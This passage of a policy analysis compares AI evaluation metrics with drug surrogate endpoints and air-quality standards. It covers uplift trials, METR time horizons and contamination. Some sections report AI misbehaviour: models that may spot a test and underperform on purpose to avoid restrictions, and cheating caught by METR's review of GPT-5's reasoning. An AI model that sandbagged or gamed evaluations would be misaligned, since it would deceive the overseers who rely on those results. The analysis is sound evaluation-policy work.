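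The models seem to have helped most with growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). When assembling DNA, people who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models' recommendations for sequences and reagents were often wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

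The range around Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate reaches a 2.62-fold improvement at most, just below the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' range. The comparison is rough because one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured success at laboratory tasks. Newer models cannot easily explain the gap, because both studies relied on leading models from around the middle of 2025. Safeguards cannot explain it either, because the models in the laboratory study had no safety filters.

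Written tests probably overstated how much these models helped novices with physical work, but a firm answer would take a much larger trial. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. They published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. A rule that depends on this kind of trial will usually rely on evidence about an earlier generation of models.

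### Which way the errors run

A tester's mistake can trigger a decision wrongly or fail to trigger one that was needed, depending partly on the kind of test. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it refuses harmful requests. A model that has memorized the questions on a capability test will look more dangerous than it is. A model that has memorized the questions on a refusal test may have learned to refuse those particular questions, which makes it look safer than it is.

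| Problem | Likely error in a test of ability | Likely error in a test of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, when models reach the top of a test's range | Either | Missed trigger |
| Weak elicitation, when testers fail to draw out what a model can do | Missed trigger | Missed trigger |
| Test recognition, when a model behaves differently because it detects a test | Missed trigger | Missed trigger |
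| Contamination, when a model has seen the questions before | False trigger | Missed trigger |
| Hidden filters, when the provider's software blocks answers | Missed trigger | None, as long as the filter stays in place |

Most of these errors make a dangerous model look safer than it is, so rule-writers can't count on averaging several tests to cancel them out.

### Saturation and the time horizon

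When a model nearly saturates a test, its score may not show whether it has crossed a threshold, as METR's time horizon illustrates. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly saturated the test, and METR had few very long tasks that could distinguish a 12-hour model from a 60-hour one. If a duty began at 24 hours, the central estimate would put this model well below the threshold, but the range would include values far above it.

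The measured human times add further uncertainty, and some are guesses because nobody completed the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimates how this uncertainty affects the results. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from 5 to 28 hours. This is a problem for rule-writers because a threshold depends on the time horizon itself, which is less reliable than the trend that forecasters can use.

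Equal steps on the scale also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a temperature scale does. Scores can usually rank models, but a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. A buffer of "half the threshold" may therefore be generous in one part of a scale and almost nothing in another.

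Adding harder tasks is the obvious fix, but it is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than $1 million, excluding task design.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update extended its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that requires judgment than on coding. METR's researchers found little use for the AI evaluations that models designed, and the models graded philosophical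 arguments worse than people did.

Open-ended tasks can measure higher levels of ability, but a computer can't check the answers automatically. Someone has to judge whether a research plan is good, and experts may disagree. An open-ended test that replaces a saturated one, where models already score near the maximum, may therefore be less precise than the original was before it saturated. A saturated test can lead to a false trigger if the duty applies once the test can no longer rule out danger, or to a missed trigger if the duty applies only after a clear demonstration of danger.

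### Ability that testers fail to see

Elicitation is weak when testers do not get a model's best performance. Zhang and colleagues found that, on many of their tests, a model working alone beat novices who had access to several models. The novices must have ignored good answers, asked poor questions or failed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who judged the models only by the novices' results would have underestimated them.

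Whether this is an error depends on the rule. If the rule concerns the help that novices get in practice, the measurement should include their clumsiness. But novices may learn to use models better, and developers may build tools that do the prompting for them. A result from 2025 would then understate the help available later from the same model. More use does not reliably bring more success, though. Among Hong and colleagues' participants, neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted who managed to grow cells.

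The software around a model also matters. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, where many programmers use them. It argues that such tools drove much of the practical progress of 2025, more than better models did. The criticism is plausible, but the essay does not measure how much METR's scores would have risen with these tools.

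A model may also recognize a test from its artificial scenario or familiar format, then answer badly to avoid restrictions or behave unusually well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while working, and METR concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. The same review caught many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores by giving a model credit for work it could not do.

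This evidence is reassuring about GPT-5 but only moderately reassuring about the method. Reviewers can detect a strategy that appears in the written reasoning, but a model might not write it down. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and an outside evaluator would not have those answers without the company's cooperation. METR expects the approach to need considerable work as models improve.

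### Familiar questions and lenient judges

Contamination usually happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions and answers from the internet. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the problem arose with human participants, a few of whom found questions from two of the eight tests posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of these tests and asked participants not to look at the answers on the other. Both groups could search the internet, so leaked answers could also have helped the group without models, making the benefit of models look smaller.

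Developers can produce a similar effect without leaking anything, by training on problems like the ones in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite at one time had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models, so one extra success would change the success rate there by 7 percentage points. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning tasks, which companies have commercial reasons to train on anyway. The resulting skill may be real, but narrow practice can falsely trigger a rule that treats the time horizon as a sign of general research ability.

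Automated grading also inflates scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and used an AI system to grade the responses. On a sample that three human experts also graded, the AI grader put the responses in a broadly similar order. But on 100-point scales, its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for how well models resisted misuse and 18.4 points higher for how usable the harmful answers were. The first error makes a model look safer, while the second makes it look more dangerous. The paper therefore uses the grader only to rank models. Setting a threshold at, say, 60 points would require experts or a correction for the grader's bias.

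### Filters that look like inability

When a model gives no answer, an outside evaluator may not know why. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have declined, or the provider's software may have intercepted the request. Jin and colleagues separated explicit refusals from silent blocking by the provider. Silent blocking rates varied between models and reached 78.6%. Separating the two changed how the models ranked on expected harm. Models with similar knowledge also differed widely in their resistance to misuse, so strong resistance did not mean that a model lacked knowledge.

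Test scores can easily make a refusal look like inability. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on a long virology task, they scored every refusal as zero. This is a sensible way to estimate what a user would get from the public service, but a poor way to find out what the models know. A regulator who reads the score as a measure of capability could miss a threshold that the model has already crossed.

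The distinction between a model and its filter matters because filters can fail or be removed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the filter, and a provider can loosen the filter overnight without changing the model. An evaluator therefore has to test the model with the filter off to find out whether it needs stronger security, and only the developer can arrange that. The filter needs to be on when the evaluator is judging whether the public service is safe enough to keep running.

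## How drug regulators act on unproven markers

Drug regulators have based binding decisions on uncertain metrics for more than thirty years. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to approve some drugs because they changed a marker, such as the size of a tumor, before anyone knew whether the drugs helped patients live longer. The manufacturers then had to run trials to find out. Those trials give an idea of how often the markers correctly predicted that a drug would help patients. Nobody yet has a similar estimate for AI safety metrics.

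### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers measure in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, grades markers by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure is one, because many kinds of drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. A marker with weaker evidence that is still "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, the provisional kind that began in 1992. Other markers can support neither. Fever is an example, because a drug that lowers it may do nothing about the infection.

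The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, set out its central condition, which in simplified form is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate marker and Z is the treatment. The criterion holds if, once you know the marker, also knowing the treatment does not help you predict the outcome. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Two patients with the same blood pressure then have the same risk of a stroke, even if only one takes the drug. If the drug also makes blood clot more easily, the patient who takes it has a higher risk than the one who does not, and the criterion fails.

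Most drugs do more than one thing to the body, so few markers capture a drug's whole effect, and it is hard to show that one does. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually lacks the statistical power to show this. A small trial can easily miss the part of a drug's effect on the outcome that the marker doesn't capture, which makes the marker look complete when it isn't. Comparing patients with the same marker value also undoes some of the benefit of randomization, because someone who has low blood pressure without the drug may be healthier in other ways than someone who needed the drug to lower it.

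Even a marker that meets the criterion can wrongly suggest that a drug helps. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) shows that a drug can make the outcome worse even when it improves the marker on average and a better marker improves the outcome on average. This could happen if the drug improves the marker in many people who benefit little from the change and worsens it in a few who are badly harmed as a result.

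### Comparing many trials

Because of these problems, researchers usually compare the results of many trials. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the marker, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then check how well one predicts the other:

βᵢ = c + d × αᵢ + errorᵢ

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains, from 0 to 1. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) distinguishes this from individual-level association, which is how closely the marker and the outcome go together among patients after adjusting for treatment. Patients whose tumors shrink may live longer partly because they were stronger to begin with. In that case the individual-level association would be high, but a drug that shrank more tumors might not extend anyone's life. The trial-level association matters more for approval, which depends on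 what the drug does.

A regulator also needs to know how much a drug must change the marker. Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that lets researchers conclude the drug will also affect the outcome. If this threshold were a 10-point fall in blood pressure, a drug that lowered it by only 4 points would not qualify.

*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) calls this approach the gold standard but points out that it rests on untestable assumptions. The approach also needs many trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, and the next drug may not work like the earlier ones.

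### Three markers and how they fared

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports a test of that belief, in which researchers randomly assigned patients to take a drug or a placebo. They enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the results on this marker were as favorable to the drugs as possible.

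Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent but which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so doctors would have had no warning from them. The researchers could not explain the deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they continued with a third drug, moricizine. They stopped that part of the trial early too, because more patients died on the drug than on a placebo in the first two weeks.

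Extra heartbeats helped identify which patients were in danger but were a poor guide to treatment. The FDA's guidance cites this as an example of a correlation that failed, along with drugs that raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, without the expected benefit to the heart.

**HIV viral load**, the amount of virus in the blood, proved a much better marker. In the ACTG 320 trial, published in 1997, researchers randomly assigned 1,156 people with advanced infections to take either two drugs or the same two plus indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs. The three-drug combination lowered viral load much further. Over about 38 weeks, 6% of the people taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking two drugs. Later trials of other HIV drugs showed the same pattern, and the FDA came to accept viral load as a basis for full approval.

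Viral load was probably a reliable marker because the virus causes the disease, and because drugs that attack the virus in different ways gave consistent results. The count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, was less reliable. In the Concorde trial of 1,749 people, early treatment with zidovudine raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92% with early treatment and 94% with delayed. Both markers had a plausible biological link to the disease, so doctors could not have used plausibility alone to decide which one to trust.

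**Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease.** Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and researchers have long disputed whether removing it helps patients. Biogen tested its drug aducanumab in two trials of the same design, with about 3,300 participants in total, and stopped both in 2019 when an early analysis suggested they would fail. Fuller data showed the drug removed amyloid in both trials. At the high dose, patients declined 22% more slowly than on placebo in one trial and no more slowly in the other.

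The FDA's outside advisers voted against ordinary approval for Biogen's drug aducanumab. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, on the grounds that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and approved the drug in June 2021. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that this was so contentious because accelerated approval is meant for the period before evidence about patients exists, but here the evidence existed and the advisers had found it inadequate. Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for this class of drugs only if more evidence was collected. Biogen took aducanumab off the market in 2024, BioPharma Dive reports.

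Trials of two later drugs gave the marker more support. In the Clarity AD trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of impairment, the lecanemab group worsened by 1.21 points and the placebo group by 1.66. Lecanemab received full approval in July 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). Donanemab slowed decline by about 0.7 points in a trial of 1,736 people. But gantenerumab, which also removes amyloid, produced no significant slowing in two large trials.

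These results make amyloid a more credible marker than it was in 2021, but they do not justify the decision on aducanumab, which rested on two conflicting trials. They also suggest that removing a lot of amyloid produces a small benefit, and doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice it. The drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and an amyloid scan does not show how these harms compare with the benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of surrogates, which predict a drug's benefits but not its risks.

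### Accelerated approval as a procedure

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* sets out the procedure. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the FDA must consider how severe and rare it is and whether patients have other treatments. The manufacturer must show that the drug changes a marker "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or improves an early clinical sign that probably predicts a later outcome such as death.

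This standard is looser only about the link between the marker and the benefit. According to the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer still needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug is effective, which in practice means solid proof that it changes the marker. To judge the link, the agency considers how well scientists understand the disease, whether the marker tracks the outcome in patient studies, and whether other drugs, preferably closely related ones, have helped patients by changing the marker. It may also require a minimum effect on the marker, especially if the drug has serious risks.

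By the date it approves a drug, the FDA must specify conditions for a confirmatory trial, the later study that checks whether patients benefit. These can include enrollment targets and a completion date. The manufacturer reports progress about every 180 days, and the drug's label describes the remaining uncertainty. The agency intends to require that the trial be under way before approval, except in limited circumstances.

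The FDA can withdraw approval through an expedited process on any of four grounds:

- The manufacturer does not carry out the required trial with due diligence.
- The trial fails to verify the benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug has not been shown to be safe or effective.
- The manufacturer promotes the drug with false or misleading material.

The manufacturer is entitled to notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the manufacturer can ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter. An appeal goes to the FDA's commissioner or to someone who took no part in the proposal. That person cannot report to anyone who did, except the commissioner.

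### How often the markers were right

Ronnebaum, in *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, reviewed accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines, gene therapies and some other products. Trials had verified a benefit for 60% of the approved uses, 26% were still awaiting a result, and the FDA or the manufacturer had withdrawn 14%. Of all approved uses, 8% were withdrawn for lack of benefit, 3% because there was no trial, and 2% for safety. About four in five of the uses with a final decision therefore kept their approval.

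That figure probably overstates how well the markers predicted what patients care about most. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs and found that 34 showed a significant effect on survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed a significant improvement. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that a real survival benefit may not be detected in some trials, for instance because patients on the older treatment switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. But the FDA has accepted a second surrogate marker as confirmation of the first. One third of the cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 for delaying tumor growth, and later won full approval, had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

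The benefits of acting early can still be large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The gains were probably very uneven, since *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* found evidence of longer survival for 27 of 90 approved uses, no such evidence for 30, and an unknown effect for 33.

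Confirmatory trials were persistently delayed. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. A manufacturer can sell its drug during the trial, so it has little financial reason to quickly finish a trial that might end those sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial, where they might receive a placebo, once they can get the drug from their doctor.

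Withdrawal could be slow even after a clear failure. Manufacturers have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Withdrawing Avastin's approval for breast cancer took 11 months, and withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, took 30. Patients can also resist withdrawal. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received accelerated approval in 2023 because it produced a shortened form of a missing muscle protein. In the confirmatory trial, children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale with the drug and by 1.9 points with placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave the drug full approval in 2024 for children who could walk. *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) reports that the agency did so against the advice of three review teams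 and two senior officials.

Officials have also relaxed the standard for the marker itself. Exondys 51, an earlier drug for Duchenne, was meant to raise the same protein. FDA staff thought that reaching 10% of the normal level might plausibly help patients. The drug reached less than 1%, but the agency approved it in 2016 after senior officials overruled the reviewers. It is still on sale, although its benefit has not been confirmed. Axios (2025) reports that the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about Exondys 51, Makena and aducanumab. The inspectors had no such concerns about the other 21, even though they had chosen 10 of the 24 because people had flagged them as possible problems.

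### The 2022 reform and its results

Congress reformed the accelerated approval procedure in late 2022, after the dispute over aducanumab. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and it can withdraw approval faster. Manufacturers must report on their progress twice as often. In 2025 the agency said it would consider a trial under way if enrollment had begun, the completion date was realistic and the manufacturer was making progress toward it. In the only contested withdrawal under the new rules, the cancer drug Pepaxto was off the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it.

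Decisions on cancer drugs had already sped up. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew 6 accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to when drugs were approved, part of the fall may be an artifact, because the slowest withdrawals from the recent period have not happened yet and so are missing from the average.

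The FDA granted 12 new accelerated approvals between January 1 and December 4, 2025, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. Elevidys was one test of the reform that year. After reports that two patients who could not walk had died of liver failure, the agency asked the manufacturer to stop shipments, and in November it limited the drug to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning. The failed trial had not led to that restriction. Also in November, the manufacturer published the results of failed confirmatory trials of two related Duchenne drugs and said that it would seek full approval for them anyway.

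In 2026 the FDA was stricter about cancer drugs. In September, Merck and Daiichi gave up on accelerated approval for a lung cancer drug after the agency indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). In November, the agency rejected ivonescimab for a form of lung cancer because the drug had initially failed to extend survival (Gardner 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

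Most of the delay in withdrawing Zepzelca came from waiting for trial results. The FDA approved the drug in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown despite earlier chemotherapy, because it shrank tumors. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the confirmatory trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with chemotherapy. The manufacturer announced the result on June 12, 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew the approval less than four months later, on September 30. Faster withdrawal can do little about the six-year wait, so the requirement to start trials early may turn out to be the more important half of the reform.

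### From drugs to AI

A drug marker gives a regulator a reason to permit something. A hazard metric may allow a developer to release a model if the score is low, or require the developer to restrict one if the score is high. These uses create different incentives and risks.

| | Drug marker that permits sale | Low hazard score that permits release | High hazard score that restricts a model |
|---|---|---|---|
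| Result the company wants | A large effect | A low score | A low score |
| Cost if the metric misleads | Patients take a useless or harmful drug | The public is exposed to a dangerous model | Users lose a harmless and useful model |
| Company's interest in a follow-up study | To delay it | To delay it | To finish it quickly |
| Reversing the decision | The regulator withdraws approval | Possible for an online service, impossible once anyone can download the model | The regulator lifts the restriction |

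The drug precedent is most worrying for a rule that permits release. Such a rule would give AI developers the same reason to delay follow-up studies that drug manufacturers have had, and a mistaken release sometimes could not be undone. A provisional restriction creates better incentives, because the developer can end it only by producing evidence. However, it is a heavier imposition than the drug case suggests. Drugs are prohibited until approved, so accelerated approval lets a manufacturer sell a drug it otherwise could not. AI developers can generally release a model unless a rule stops them, so a restriction based on weak evidence takes away a freedom they already had and denies their users access to the model.

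Confirming that a marker predicts the outcome is harder. The FDA's guidance excludes accelerated approval when an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible. By that standard, a regulator could not provisionally accept a virology score as a predictor of epidemics, because no trial will check the prediction. A regulator also cannot count on smaller incidents to give a warning. In the heart trial, nonfatal events were equally common in both groups, but deaths were more than twice as common in the treated group.

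A regulator could, however, provisionally accept the score as a predictor of an outcome closer to it, such as how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Researchers could then borrow the trial-level method. Each trial would compare two models, or a model with the internet alone, and record the differences in test scores and in novices' success. After enough trials, researchers could estimate how well the difference in scores predicts the difference in success, and how large a gain in score is needed to predict a real gain in success. Because this would confirm the test itself as a predictor, the results could carry over to new models without new trials for each release. The trials would be slow and expensive because each would need hundreds of people, and they would provide little evidence about a model that scored far above those already tested.

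Prentice's criterion also suggests how to check whether a score still tracks harm once developers try to lower it. A change made to lower the score corresponds to the treatment in a drug trial, and the regulator needs to know whether it reduces harm as much as it reduces the score. Trials that compare models before and after such changes would be more informative than a correlation across unmodified models.

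Several parts of the procedure do not depend on observing a catastrophe. An AI rule can demand strong evidence that a metric is measured accurately while openly accepting weaker evidence for what it means. It can state in advance the minimum score that matters, which makes it harder for officials to accept less than 1% when their staff had asked for 10%. It can require the follow-up study to begin before the decision takes effect, require progress reports to be published at fixed intervals, and let someone who was not involved in the original decision hear an appeal. It can also include a review clause that forces a new decision when the evidence arrives.

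The rule must also specify who bears the risk of an inconclusive follow-up study. In US drug law the manufacturer does, because the FDA may withdraw a drug when a trial "fails to verify" its benefit. The 2025 laboratory trial was inconclusive, with a result compatible with either no help or substantial help. A restriction that lasted until the developer ruled out substantial help would have stayed in place after that result, while one that lapsed unless the regulator demonstrated substantial help would have ended.

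## How environmental law acts on disputed science

Drug regulators can order a trial to find out whether a marker was right, but air pollution regulators usually can't, because nobody can randomly assign people to breathe dirty air for decades. Air pollution regulators rely mainly on studies of people who already live with different amounts of pollution, and scientists have long argued about what those studies prove. Even so, the United States has had binding limits on airborne particles since 1971. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed what it measures and tightened the limits several times, under a legal duty that has barely changed.

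### A lasting duty and four replaceable parts

Since Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, the law has required the head of the EPA to set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards, sets out the procedure. The agency first publishes a review of the latest science on a pollutant. It then proposes a standard based on that review, takes public comments and issues a final version, which it can later revise in the same way.

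EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) explains that the margin of safety covers uncertainty from inconclusive evidence about known hazards and from hazards that researchers have not yet identified. The Administrator can therefore prohibit pollution at levels that nobody has proved harmful. The law does not require zero risk, however, and a standard should be no stricter than necessary. The agency chooses the margin by considering how serious the health effects are, how many people are especially sensitive and how uncertain the evidence is.

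Nobody can check the air against a duty worded this generally. The EPA turns it into a testable limit by specifying four parts, which the Environmental Protection Network (2019), a group of former agency staff, lists as the indicator, averaging time, form and level. In the current annual standard for fine particles, they are as follows:

- The indicator is the quantity that monitors measure. Here it is PM2.5, the mass of particles up to about 2.5 micrometers wide in a given volume of air.
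- The averaging time is the period that each average covers, which is one year.
- The form is the statistic that regulators compare with the limit. They take the mean of three consecutive annual averages.
- The level is the number that this statistic may not exceed, 9.0 micrograms per cubic meter.

The form can matter as much as the level. The annual limit of 1971 was 75 micrograms and applied to the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very dirty days than an ordinary average does. If a town's readings were 20 on half its days and 180 on the other half, the geometric mean would be 60 and the ordinary average would be 100, so the town would have met the limit but failed it on an ordinary average. Today's daily limit of 35 micrograms applies to the 98th percentile of the year's readings, averaged over three years, so a town can exceed it on about seven days a year without a violation.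 The agency also specifies the rounding, so that an average of 15.04 meets a limit of 15.0 but 15.05 violates it, according to EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*.

Regulators can change one part of a standard without changing the others. The Federal Register (2006) notice of that year's decision on particle pollution sets out the reasons for each part in a separate section.

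### From total particles to PM2.5

The first indicator, in 1971, was total suspended particulates, meaning everything a standard sampler collected, up to about 25 to 45 micrometers across. In 1987 the EPA replaced it with PM10, particles up to about 10 micrometers wide, because these are small enough to reach the airways in the chest. Studies then linked fine particles to serious illness in places that already met the PM10 limits. These were missed triggers, since the air was dangerous but met the official limits. In 1997 the agency added separate limits for fine particles (PM2.5).

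| Year of decision | Main indicator | Daily limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic meter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Total particles | 260 | 75 |
| 1987 | PM10 | 150 | 50 |
| 1997 | PM2.5 | 65 | 15.0 |
| 2006 | PM2.5 | 35 | 15.0 |
| 2012 | PM2.5 | 35 | 12.0 |
| 2020 | PM2.5 | 35 | 12.0 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 35 | 9.0 |

Limits on different indicators are not directly comparable, because a cubic meter of air can contain far more total dust than fine dust. PM2.5 is also a crude indicator, because it measures the combined weight of all particles below a certain size, whether they are soot, sulfates or metals. Scientists have not settled which of these do the most damage, but the limit can stay in place while they study the question.

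The EPA kept PM10 as its measure for controlling coarse particles, those between 2.5 and 10 micrometers. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit struck down the agency's revised PM10 limits because the agency had not reasonably explained this choice. PM10 includes fine particles, so a high reading may be weak evidence of high coarse-particle levels. Messick described the same problem in psychological tests, where a score partly reflects something other than what the test is meant to measure. The older PM10 limits stayed in force. The agency revoked the annual limit in 2006, after concluding that the evidence did not generally link long-term exposure to coarse particles with harm, but the daily limit from 1987 still applies.

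### The committee and the five-year review

In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its standards every five years, with the first review due by the end of 1980. It also required a seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee to recommend changes. The committee must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The EPA Administrator decides whether to adopt the recommendations but must explain any important departure from them.

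The agency has never completed a particle review on time. It announced the first in 1979 and finished in 1987. The next four ended in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, six to ten years apart. A missed deadline usually has no consequence unless someone sues. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports that the agency was behind on several reviews in April 2026, but that environmental groups were not suing because they expected to dislike the results. A deadline that depends on lawsuits is therefore weakest when the people who would normally sue distrust the agency.

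The committee's advice has also depended on its membership. In 2018 the Administrator had the seven members review the particle science without the larger panel of specialists that had reviewed the plan for the work. The members split over the annual limit of 12 micrograms, and most favored keeping it. The agency's staff thought the evidence called the limit into question, but the Administrator kept it in December 2020.

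A new Administrator appointed a new committee in 2021, with a specialist panel to support it. This committee unanimously found the limit too weak. Most members recommended 8 to 10 micrograms, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The change in membership probably explains part of the reversal, but new studies had also appeared. One of the two members who served on both committees had initially supported 12 micrograms but now favored a lower limit.

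The two Administrators also derived a limit from the studies differently. In 2020 the Administrator averaged the mean pollution levels from the main US studies that used ground monitors. The result was 13.5 micrograms, which was above the existing limit and so seemed to support keeping it. In 2024 the Administrator started from the lowest mean in any key US study, 9.3 micrograms, and set the limit slightly below it.

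Industry groups argued that this reasoning supported a limit of 10 micrograms. An area's official reading usually comes from the monitor with the highest reading, so it tends to be higher than the area-wide averages in the studies. The agency had calculated that a limit 15% to 18% above a study's average, or about 10.7 to 11.0 micrograms, would generally keep exposures below that average. The D.C. Circuit still upheld 9 micrograms, because the Administrator could choose to protect people who live where the air is worst. The judges added that the evidence could also have supported other limits.

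### Where the limit of 9 micrograms stands

At the end of 2026 the limit is in force, but no area has had to write a plan to meet it. The EPA defended the limit in court in 2024, but in November 2025, under President Trump, it asked the judges to strike it down. The judges refused on June 26, 2026. The agency and industry groups had argued that the EPA needed to complete a "thorough review" of the science before revising the limit. The judges held that this requirement applies to the five-year reviews but not to faster revisions between them, because a full review each time would keep the EPA from responding promptly to new evidence.

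The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) describes the ruling as confirming that the EPA can act sooner when new science emerges. The EPA could use this freedom to tighten or loosen a limit. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026) points out that the current EPA wanted to reconsider the limit and now knows it can do so without a thorough review first. It would still have to justify a weaker limit on health grounds.

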